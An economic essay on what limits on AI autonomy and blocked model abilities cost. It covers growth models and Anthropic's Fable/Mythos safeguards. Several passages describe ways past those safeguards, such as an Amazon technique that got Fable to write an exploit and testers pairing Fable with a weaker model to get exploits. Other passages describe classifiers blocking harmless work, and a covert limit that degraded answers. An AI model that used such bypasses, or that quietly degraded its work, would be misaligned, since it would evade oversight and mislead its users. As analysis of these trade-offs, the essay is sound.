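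Companies could also rent computing power in countries outside the restrictions. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would total 2.7 times the threshold. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to five more countries,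 including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China.

### When owners remove a limit

The four devices differ in what their owners could gain by removing the cap and in how easily they could do it.

| Device | Gain from removal | Maker's control after sale | One method serves many owners? | What became of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric bicycle | a few minutes per trip, or more deliveries | usually weak | yes, for each model | still law, often evaded |
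| RTX 3060 graphics card | up to twice the mining income | through drivers, which owners could decline to update | yes | evaded, then dropped |
| DJI drone | flights in restricted areas | strong, through the app and updates | yes, for each model | replaced by a warning |
| H800 chip | a connection up to 2.25 times as fast | not needed to keep the cap | no, buyers had to redesign their training | held, but the US later barred the chip |

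An owner who thinks only of money will remove a cap if

*b* × *n* > *c* + *p* × *F*

where *b* is the benefit each time the device is used, *n* is the number of uses, *c* is the cost of removal, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty. Take the commuter who would save 27 hours a year, and suppose that this time is worth €10 an hour and that the chance of a €290 fine is 10% a year. The benefit is about €267. A €200 alteration plus the expected fine costs €229, so it barely pays in the first year, whereas the €10 app pays for itself within two months. Many cyclists would remove the cap even if the sum came out slightly against them, because they resent being held back.

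The cost of removal, *c*, falls steeply once somebody finds a method that others can copy. If finding one costs €1 million and using it is worth €50 to each owner, no single owner would pay for the search, but 100,000 owners together would gain €5 million, so somebody can profit by finding the method and selling it for €20. This is why software limits on mass-produced devices are so fragile, and the same is true of safeguards in AI models that anyone can download. DeepSeek published its communication software, but its redesign spread less easily because much of it was specific to one kind of model.

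A maker can fix the weakness, but this works only if owners need its updates, and miners with a working old driver did not. Jansen and Winninghoff found that one way of unlocking bicycles no longer worked on newer models, though this did not affect bicycles already sold. The maker must also want to keep the cap. Nvidia had a reason to defend the mining limit because it sold separate cards to miners, while some of the Dutch cyclists had a repair shop alter their bicycles.

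Buyers should be less tempted to tamper with a device if they can get the missing ability legally without too much burden. Dutch cyclists can buy a "speed pedelec", an electric bicycle that assists up to 45 km/h, but none of those interviewed had considered one. It costs much more, and its rider must wear a helmet and use the road. DJI's unlocking procedure had no such burdens, but commercial drone pilots objected to how slow it was.

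The H800 is the best example here of an unpopular limit that held. Its buyers had plenty of money and excellent engineers, and they would have gained far more from restoring the full connection speed than any cyclist would from removing a limit. Yet DeepSeek, at least, worked with the slower connection. The limit was built into the chip, so buyers could not remove it by replacing a driver or changing a setting. The H800 also shows that a durable cap may achieve little if it restricts the wrong thing, since its buyers could still train a leading model.

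## How much of AI's economic value depends on autonomy

A ban on autonomous AI would mostly prevent future growth, so economists have to estimate its cost with models, whereas the loss from slowing a chip's connection can be measured on an existing product. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them. This comparison quantifies the disagreement between Branwen, who expects agents to outperform tools, and Tegmark, who expects controllable tools to deliver most of the benefits.

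### Tool World and Agent World

In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but never does a job by itself. Output (*Y*) depends on machines and buildings (*K*), technology (*A*) and human workers (*L*):

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Agent World, AI workers join the human workforce:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ω* × *N*))^0.65

Here *N* is the number of AI workers and *ω* is the number of people each one can replace, which ranges from one to ten. The upper end allows for an AI that works around the clock and faster than a person. If an economy with 100 million workers gained 100 million AI workers with an *ω* of 1, its labour would double and its output would rise by 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), even without new machines or buildings.

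The number of AI workers depends on the stock of computing hardware, *C*:

*N* = *χ* × *C*

The economy spends 0.3% to 10% of its output on hardware, which gets 15% cheaper each year. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, AI can also help multiply itself, so *χ*, the number of AI workers per unit of hardware, rises as hardware gets cheaper. By 2045 this raises *χ* by a factor of 1.4 to 26.

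Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in *A* = *λ* × *R* × *A*^0.45

*R* is research effort, and *λ* is a constant that makes productivity initially grow at 0.9% a year, its recent rate. Because the exponent is below 1, each researcher adds a smaller percentage as knowledge accumulates. If technology quadrupled, the same number of researchers would improve it about half as fast in percentage terms.

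In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers work alongside human researchers, and each AI researcher does the work of one to 20 people.

### The results by 2045

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
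| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with Tool World | – | 1.00 | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, or a median of 2.6. Sytsma's text describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as "three times", 3.6 times and "nearly four times" as large, but the table of results supports 3.55.

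That ratio is much higher than the growth rates suggest. A gap of 3.8 points compounds to a ratio of about 2.1 over 20 years (1.058/1.020, to the power of 20), and a gap of 2.6 points to about 1.7. The average ratio is higher because a few runs grow explosively. For example, if nine runs have a gap of 2.6 points and a tenth has a gap of 14.6, the average gap is 3.8 points. But the tenth economy ends up more than 14 times as large as its Tool World counterpart, which raises the average ratio to 2.9. In some of Sytsma's runs, the ratio reaches several orders of magnitude. The ratio in a typical run is therefore closer to 1.7 than to 3.55.

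In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster than Agent World, by 0.1 points on average. AI workers in these runs are few and inefficient. The research formula for Agent World also leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers. In reality, those researchers could keep using AI as a tool, which is why Branwen thought agents can never be worse.

Compared with an economy without AI, Agent World gains 268% on average and Tool World gains 3%. Limiting AI to tools therefore removes about 99% of its economic benefit, or about 95% using the median growth rates.

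### Why tools achieve so little in the model

Much of this loss arises because, in the Tool World formula, AI can raise output only by speeding up research. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast with AI, the speedup adds nothing to output in the model. Sytsma cites evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of jobs, but uses it only to set how much AI speeds up research. If tools made every worker 14% more productive, output would rise by about 9% (1.14^0.65 ≈ 1.09), three times Tool World's entire gain.

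The assumptions behind Agent World, on the other hand, all favor it. Its AI workers can replace people in any job, so no task has to wait for a person. Sytsma notes that studies of current AI suggest it complements human work more than it replaces it, and that growth would be much slower if this continued. Sytsma also assumes that AI is safe and that the economy adjusts to it without cost. These assumptions were chosen to find an upper limit on what autonomy could be worth.

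The assumption about adjustment matters even if AI can do the work. Bryan (2025) argues in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* that the benefits of agents will lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years, because the most valuable uses require organisations and laws to change. An agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, but a human manager might refuse to sign something that nobody can read. Bryan compares agents to tractors, which did little for farming until farms had grown larger and farmers could buy suitable ploughs and hire mechanics. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the most valuable uses of AI also often involved reorganising jobs around it.

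The result also depends heavily on guesses. The most influential number is *χ*, which varies a thousandfold between runs and which Sytsma calls "highly speculative". The share of output spent on hardware and the productivity of AI researchers are the next most influential.

Sytsma also concludes that partial use of AI in research brings little benefit. In runs where AI makes up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improves. Where it makes up at least 90%, the report gives three different figures for the advantage over Tool World in 2045: more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points. But in the runs with the most AI researchers, AI workers are also cheap and plentiful in the rest of the economy, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a government limited AI to half of all research jobs and let it spread freely in other work.

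### How much safety would justify a restriction

Sytsma calculated that the benefits of Tool World, in safety or otherwise, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025 to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The lower figure applies to a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

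These losses are small compared with a catastrophe. If losing control of AI would do as much harm as losing 100 years of today's output, a restriction would need to lower the probability of that outcome by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, or by 2.4 to 7.7 points on the longer view. So even in a model that makes the cap extremely costly, people could reasonably support it if they take the risk seriously, but not if they consider the risk negligible.

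A temporary cap costs less. Sytsma estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's output, so a two-year delay would cost about as much as the lowest threshold for a 20-year restriction. But the method moves the whole economy forward by a year, so it also counts growth that would have happened anyway. The same method gives about 20% for an economy growing at 2% without AI. Subtracting this leaves about 40%, which extends the break-even delay to roughly three years.

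### When a few human tasks hold everything back

Other economists assume that tasks depend on one another. A house needs both a design and a roof, and faster design can't make up for a shortage of roofers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slowest tasks "weak links" and calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

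Here *s* is the share of the economy's output that pays for the automated tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula applies when *σ* is below 1, which means every task is essential. The table gives the increase in output from automating software and from automating half of all human labour, which Jones and Tonetti use to represent cognitive work.

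| *σ* | Software (2% of output) | Cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which perfect automation of all cognitive work would raise output by only about 19% (they give 18%). Banning that automation would then reduce potential output by at most about a sixth. At 0.75, the same ban would reduce it by 70%. The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If displaced office workers became builders and nurses, both the gain from automation and the loss from the ban would be larger.

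RAND's Agent World has no weak links in its labour force, because AI can replace any worker. That difference explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion, Jones and Jones found in 2019 that such bottlenecks could restrain growth, but that growth could still explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas. Acemoglu's estimate is much lower still, at most 0.66% over ten years, but Aghion and Bunel questioned some of its inputs and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points *a year*.

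The history of computing gives some support to the idea that bottlenecks limit productivity gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

However, a cap could still sacrifice much of AI's value despite bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened to American productivity if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks from people. At least 87% of the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The loss falls to 57% with a *σ* of 0.1, and the estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of when machines took over each task. Still, the scenario closely matches a lasting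 cap on autonomy, under which machines would get better at their existing jobs while the tasks reserved for people increasingly held everything else back.

Such a cap would cost little at first and more over time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In their faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a mathematical result, not a forecast, but it shows that reserving even a few essential tasks for people could eventually limit income a great deal.

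Jones argues that large gains cannot come until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Until then, by the logic of Amdahl's law, removing a human step gains little if something slower limits the speed of the whole process.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the next few years. One setting in its model is how far AI replaces people rather than assisting them; others are how many tasks AI affects and how widely people use it. In the paper's three scenarios, output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. Faster research contributes less than 1% to productivity in every scenario, because physical tasks such as laboratory work hold it back. The paper treats this estimate as a lower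 bound, since the model omits some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes that bottlenecks will last. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, well above Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than they assume. If that is right, a cap on autonomy would become very costly within about a decade.

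### Delegated and supervised use

People currently delegate some tasks to AI and collaborate with it on others. Anthropic classes a conversation with Claude as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented if the two work on it together. In November 2025, 45% of conversations were automated and 52% augmented, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. PPC Land reports that the augmented share was 53% in February 2026. The automated share includes exchanges in which the user asks for changes, such as a more casual version of an email, so it overstates how much work people leave unsupervised.

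Delegation in chat has not increased steadily. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, but collaboration then became more common again. Much of the delegated work has moved to agents such as Claude Code, which chat figures leave out.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared how people got the same kinds of output from different products. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of exchange in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but a single instruction in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of autonomy, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used the mid-sized model, Sonnet. So people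 often supervise AI because of the product they are using, rather than because the model needs help. But the number of instructions doesn't measure how good the finished articles were or how carefully the users checked them.

People also stay more involved in work that pays more. In the chat and Cowork data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third. The supervised share of AI use may therefore be larger when measured by value than by number of conversations. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable for those tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task.

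Figures from OpenAI suggest much more delegation, at least among businesses. In June 2026, its agent Codex produced 64% of the text that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT (OpenAI, *From assistance to execution*, 2026). This share of text overstates the share of tasks delegated, because agents write far more per task than chatbots do. If a delegated task produced 50 times as much text as a chat, agents would produce 64% of the text by doing 3.4% of the tasks. In a 28-day period, 17.3% of organisational users and fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex (Vaughan, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026).

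OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, about 26% of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken a person more than eight hours. The figure relies on an AI's estimates of how long people would take.

### Measured gains from removing human steps

Wider use of agents does not show how much value was lost by having people do some of the steps. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's paper has no data on whether agents improved the quality of work or reduced the total time it took, and that testing and checking could take up the time saved on writing code. In Anthropic's June survey, 86% of respondents said AI made them faster, but they were rating their own work, and the figure includes supervised use.

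Claude Code's auto mode allows a more direct comparison, because it removes one human step, the approval of each action. Requiring that approval seems to have reduced customers' output by roughly a fifth. That is far less than the 95% to 99% in RAND's model, but the two figures measure different things, because the teams that kept approvals still had an agent writing their code, whereas Tool World has no agents.

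A stricter rule would require people to read everything their agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, although the tools may have become more capable at the same time. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week, and the whole week if the agents' output doubled. Employees are instead building tools to monitor what the agents do.

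## AI models released with some abilities blocked

Blocking particular subjects affects far fewer tasks than making people approve or read an agent's work, which slows almost everything the agent does. Two Anthropic products offer a rare chance to see how much value such blocks remove. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has blocks on much of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos has some of those blocks lifted and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

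The pair comes close to an experiment, because any difference between the two models on the same task must come from the blocks. Comparing their customers is less useful, because the people with access to Mythos are mostly specialists who would have used the model differently anyway.

### Classifiers, fallbacks and trusted access

Fable's blocks depend on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's best widely available model. The classifiers also check for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

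A user loses less when a request falls back to Opus than when it is refused. The loss is only the difference between Fable's answer and Opus's, which may be tiny for a simple question and large for a hard one.

The classifiers cannot cleanly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because a company searching its own software for weaknesses asks much the same questions as a thief. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. This margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. It also makes minor jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the classifiers) less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the harmless requests within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

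Trusted access lifts a block for vetted users. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It planned a separate scheme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones, so each group would get only the blocked ability it needed.

### Releasing early with broad blocks

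Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that holding the model back until its classifiers were more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company chose to block almost all biology at first, because misuse could be catastrophic and people who used the model for other work could start immediately. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

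The reasoning is sound if the alternative was to wait. Suppose refining the classifiers takes two months and the blocks remove 5% of the model's value in the meantime. Releasing early gives customers 95% of the value for those two months, and waiting gives them none. A biologist whose questions all fall back to Opus 4.8 is no better or worse off after the early release, because that model was already on sale. However, this doesn't show that the blocks had to be so broad, and Anthropic is judging its own decision.

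A model can lose even more of its value if a government considers its blocks too weak. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the United States put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out until 1 July.

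Those 19 days are about 5% of a year, so a typical customer lost about as much value from the shutdown as they would have from a full year of fallbacks that made 5% of sessions worthless. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the writer's software project stopped because Opus was much less accurate at the work.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had exposed little that wasn't already available. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

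### What the 5% average leaves out

Anthropic found in its early data that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and it described Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively the same as Mythos's. The share of value lost can be higher or lower than the share of sessions with fallbacks, because it depends on how much those sessions are worth and how good the weaker model's answers are. The table shows the share of Fable's total value that the blocks would remove if 5% of sessions had fallbacks.

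| Value held by those sessions | Opus does 80% as well | Opus does half as well | Opus's answer is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the total | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 30% of the total | 6% | 15% | 30% |

The same 5% of sessions could therefore mean losing from 1% to 30% of the model's value. Sessions on drug design or network defence may well be worth more than average, although nobody has published figures on this.

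An average rate also doesn't show how often any one user has a fallback. If 4% of customers work in security or biology and have a fallback in every session, while everyone else has one in 1% of sessions, the overall rate is only about 5% (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05).

Long sessions are more likely than short ones to set off a false alarm. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a session of ten requests would have a 5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰). A session of 200 requests, which an agent can easily reach, would have a 63% chance. Anthropic says that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so false alarms may be most common on the tasks where losing Fable matters most.

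The number of fallbacks can also fall because users leave, which is not an improvement. A biologist who gives up on Fable after a week of fallbacks no longer adds to the count.

On the other hand, a session counts as having a fallback even if Opus answered only one question out of fifty, so the 5% could overstate the loss unless that one answer spoiled the rest of the work.

### Biology

The largest known gap between the blocked and unblocked model is in drug design. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers sped up parts of the process about tenfold with Mythos 5. In one study of 14 proteins, the model worked without human help and matched or beat skilled people. It chose where on each protein a drug should attach, ran the design software and recovered from failed attempts. Nine of the proteins yielded strong candidates for drug design.

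The tenfold figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't measure what a biologist using Fable loses, which is the difference between Mythos and Opus 4.8. In a blind comparison that comes closer to measuring this loss, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equally good models. But this preference rate doesn't measure how much better the hypotheses were.

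The value of a tenfold speed-up in protein design also depends on the customer. By Amdahl's law, a company that also has to run clinical trials would save only a small part of its total time. A firm that only designs proteins could in principle produce ten times as much, so if Opus gave it no speed-up, the block would remove 90% of its potential output.

On 7 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier by rewriting the rules for which requests to block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, along with doctors and nurses. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before the update, users had complained about harmless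 requests being blocked and sessions stopping in the middle of a task.

Even so, Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. An 85% fall in fallbacks can therefore reduce lost value by much less than 85%. In a hypothetical case, 85 of every 100 fallbacks concern everyday health and cost the user €1 each, because Opus explains a blood test almost as well as Fable. The other 15 interrupt research and cost €100 each. Removing the 85 cuts the total loss by about 5%, from €1,585 to €1,500.

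The gap may have widened in September with the next version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed molecules meant to attach to 12 target proteins, and that nearly half of its designs worked when two outside organisations tested them, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. To get ten working molecules, a laboratory would need to make and test about 20 of Mythos's designs, rather than 67 to 100 at the usual rate. Again, the comparison is with the field as a whole, not with Opus.

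Biologists can regain this ability through the Life Sciences Verification Program, a trusted access scheme that Anthropic developed with the US government. By September the program had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic sold discounted plans to scientists in the meantime, but biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models, according to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*.

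General progress in AI makes up for some of the value lost by blocking abilities. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older ones in the same family because they refuse risky tasks. Yet frontier models as a group keep improving, even when the tests count every refusal as a failure. A capped model can still be more useful to a biologist than an uncapped one from a year earlier.

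### Cybersecurity and ordinary coding

Security specialists ran into far more fallbacks than the average user. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable passed his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that even terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a published vulnerability, frequently triggered a fallback. Anthropic's 5% figure is the share of sessions with any fallback, justified or not, though the practitioner took it for a false-alarm rate. These are a few people's early impressions, but they are consistent with the 5% average because most users are unaffected.

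Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has looser restrictions than Fable 5. Anthropic says that its new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms, and that Claude Code users can expect them to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of the reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write exploits, scan compiled programs for weaknesses or do penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the vulnerabilities. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1 remained more likely than Opus 5 to trigger a block.

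The same release included the clearest measurement of how much the blocks reduced performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an AI agent completes long technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a note in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. None of the 66 tasks is about hacking. They cover subjects such as physics simulation, mathematical proofs and graphics-chip performance, so as paddo points out, the whole gap comes from work that the safeguards were not meant to affect.

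The blocks removed 5.1 points, or about 8% of the unblocked model's score. The unblocked model had beaten Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, by 8.6 points, so the blocks removed 59% of its lead. A customer deciding whether to pay double for Fable cares about the 59%.

The gap between the two models' scores is only three or four tasks and could partly be chance. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points if the errors were independent. Both models attempted the same tasks, which should make the comparison more reliable than this estimate suggests. Newer safeguards would probably have interrupted fewer tasks.

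In July, many users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent during its suspension. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found that the model was unchanged but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's news digest *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* mentions another benchmark on which Fable scored about 10 points lower than in June, although its scores on some kinds of task hardly changed.

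### Whether the weaker model is safer

A fallback keeps dangerous abilities away from the user, but it also has a less robust model answer the most suspicious requests. In one Anthropic test of how well Fable 5.1 resisted attackers with its safeguards on, the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came from the fallback model's responses, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable answered itself, as paddo reports from the company's safety document.

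The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weaker model, which received the requests that looked worst. But according to the same document, Fable with fallbacks behaves slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. Refusing flagged requests outright would avoid this, but it would be worse for users whose flagged requests are harmless.

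Combining models can also get around a block. According to paddo, testers at an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, could not get Fable 5.1 alone to write a working exploit in 74 hours and 6,500 requests. They got four by adding a second, weaker model. The block held for the abilities that only Fable had, which were the ones Anthropic had designed it to protect.

### The hidden limit on AI development

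Anthropic applied one of Fable 5's limits without notifying users. It was worried that the model would help other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, so it weakened Fable's answers to requests about training large language models or designing the chips that run them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph from the model's 319-page system card, a document that describes its abilities and safety tests. The safeguards would alter the user's instructions, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version, rather than fall back to another model.

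Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own traffic affected would be much larger. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would weaken at least 30% of their answers (0.03/0.1). If they sent ten times the average, it would weaken at least 3%.

Critics objected within hours, mostly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his professional work. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

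A hidden limit can take up far more of users' time than a visible one. Suppose a system weakens ten of the 1,000 answers it gives a researcher, and each takes half an hour to redo. If the system marks those ten, the researcher spends five hours redoing them. If it doesn't, the researcher first has to check all 1,000, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. Users who received no weakened answers have the same reason to check, because they can't tell that they were unaffected. Hiding a limit does make it harder to evade, because a user who sees a notice can immediately rephrase the request or try another model.

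Others objected that the limit exempted Anthropic itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Part of the model's value comes from having an advantage over competitors, so limiting only competitors helps Anthropic, just as a trading delay helps a firm that is exempt from it. Anthropic's stated aim was safety, but the limit would also have protected its lead.

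Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new classifiers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, requests about building highly capable AI now lead to a refusal or a fallback, and the user gets a notice either way. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

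### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic's main rivals have also held back parts of their best models. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical", which no earlier model had received. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them.

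OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking ability (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). According to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*), the company was being especially cautious after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra designed to keep vulnerability research within its agreed scope (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). As with Mythos, the specialists' product is separate from the general one.

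Google restricted access to the whole of Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days. On 30 September it said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) explained that the first users were a very limited group working mainly on cyber defence, and that Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

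A delay affects every customer equally, including the great majority who would never ask about hacking. Leading models stay new for less than a year. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69. If Argon lasts as long as Fable 5 did, the 13-day delay used up about 15% of its time as Google's newest model.

The delay gave defenders a head start, which a permanent block on the public version cannot do. Google's trusted access scheme gives that head start to governments, healthcare providers and telephone companies, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Defenders who find a weakness first can repair it before attackers have the same tool. That advantage is greatest in the first weeks, though 13 days is a short time to repair a hospital's software.

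### Lost customers

If the blocks had destroyed most of Fable's value, we would expect customers to have left or refused to pay, but there is little public evidence that they did. Lambert reports that the hidden limit gave colleagues who build open models a new sense of purpose, and argues that people need AI they can modify and control. That could eventually draw customers away, but it doesn't show how many have already left.

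Customers who want unrestricted hacking tools also have few alternatives. OpenAI, too, reserves Astra's full abilities for approved users, so a penetration-testing firm that left Anthropic would face a similar block. The firm could remove the safeguards from an open model, but would probably have to accept weaker performance. Because the leading companies set similar limits, each is less likely to lose customers to the others over them.

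Blocking some abilities could reduce Anthropic's revenue even from customers who stay. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so a biologist whose requests mostly fell back to another model could switch to Opus. Anthropic would then earn half as much per token from that customer.

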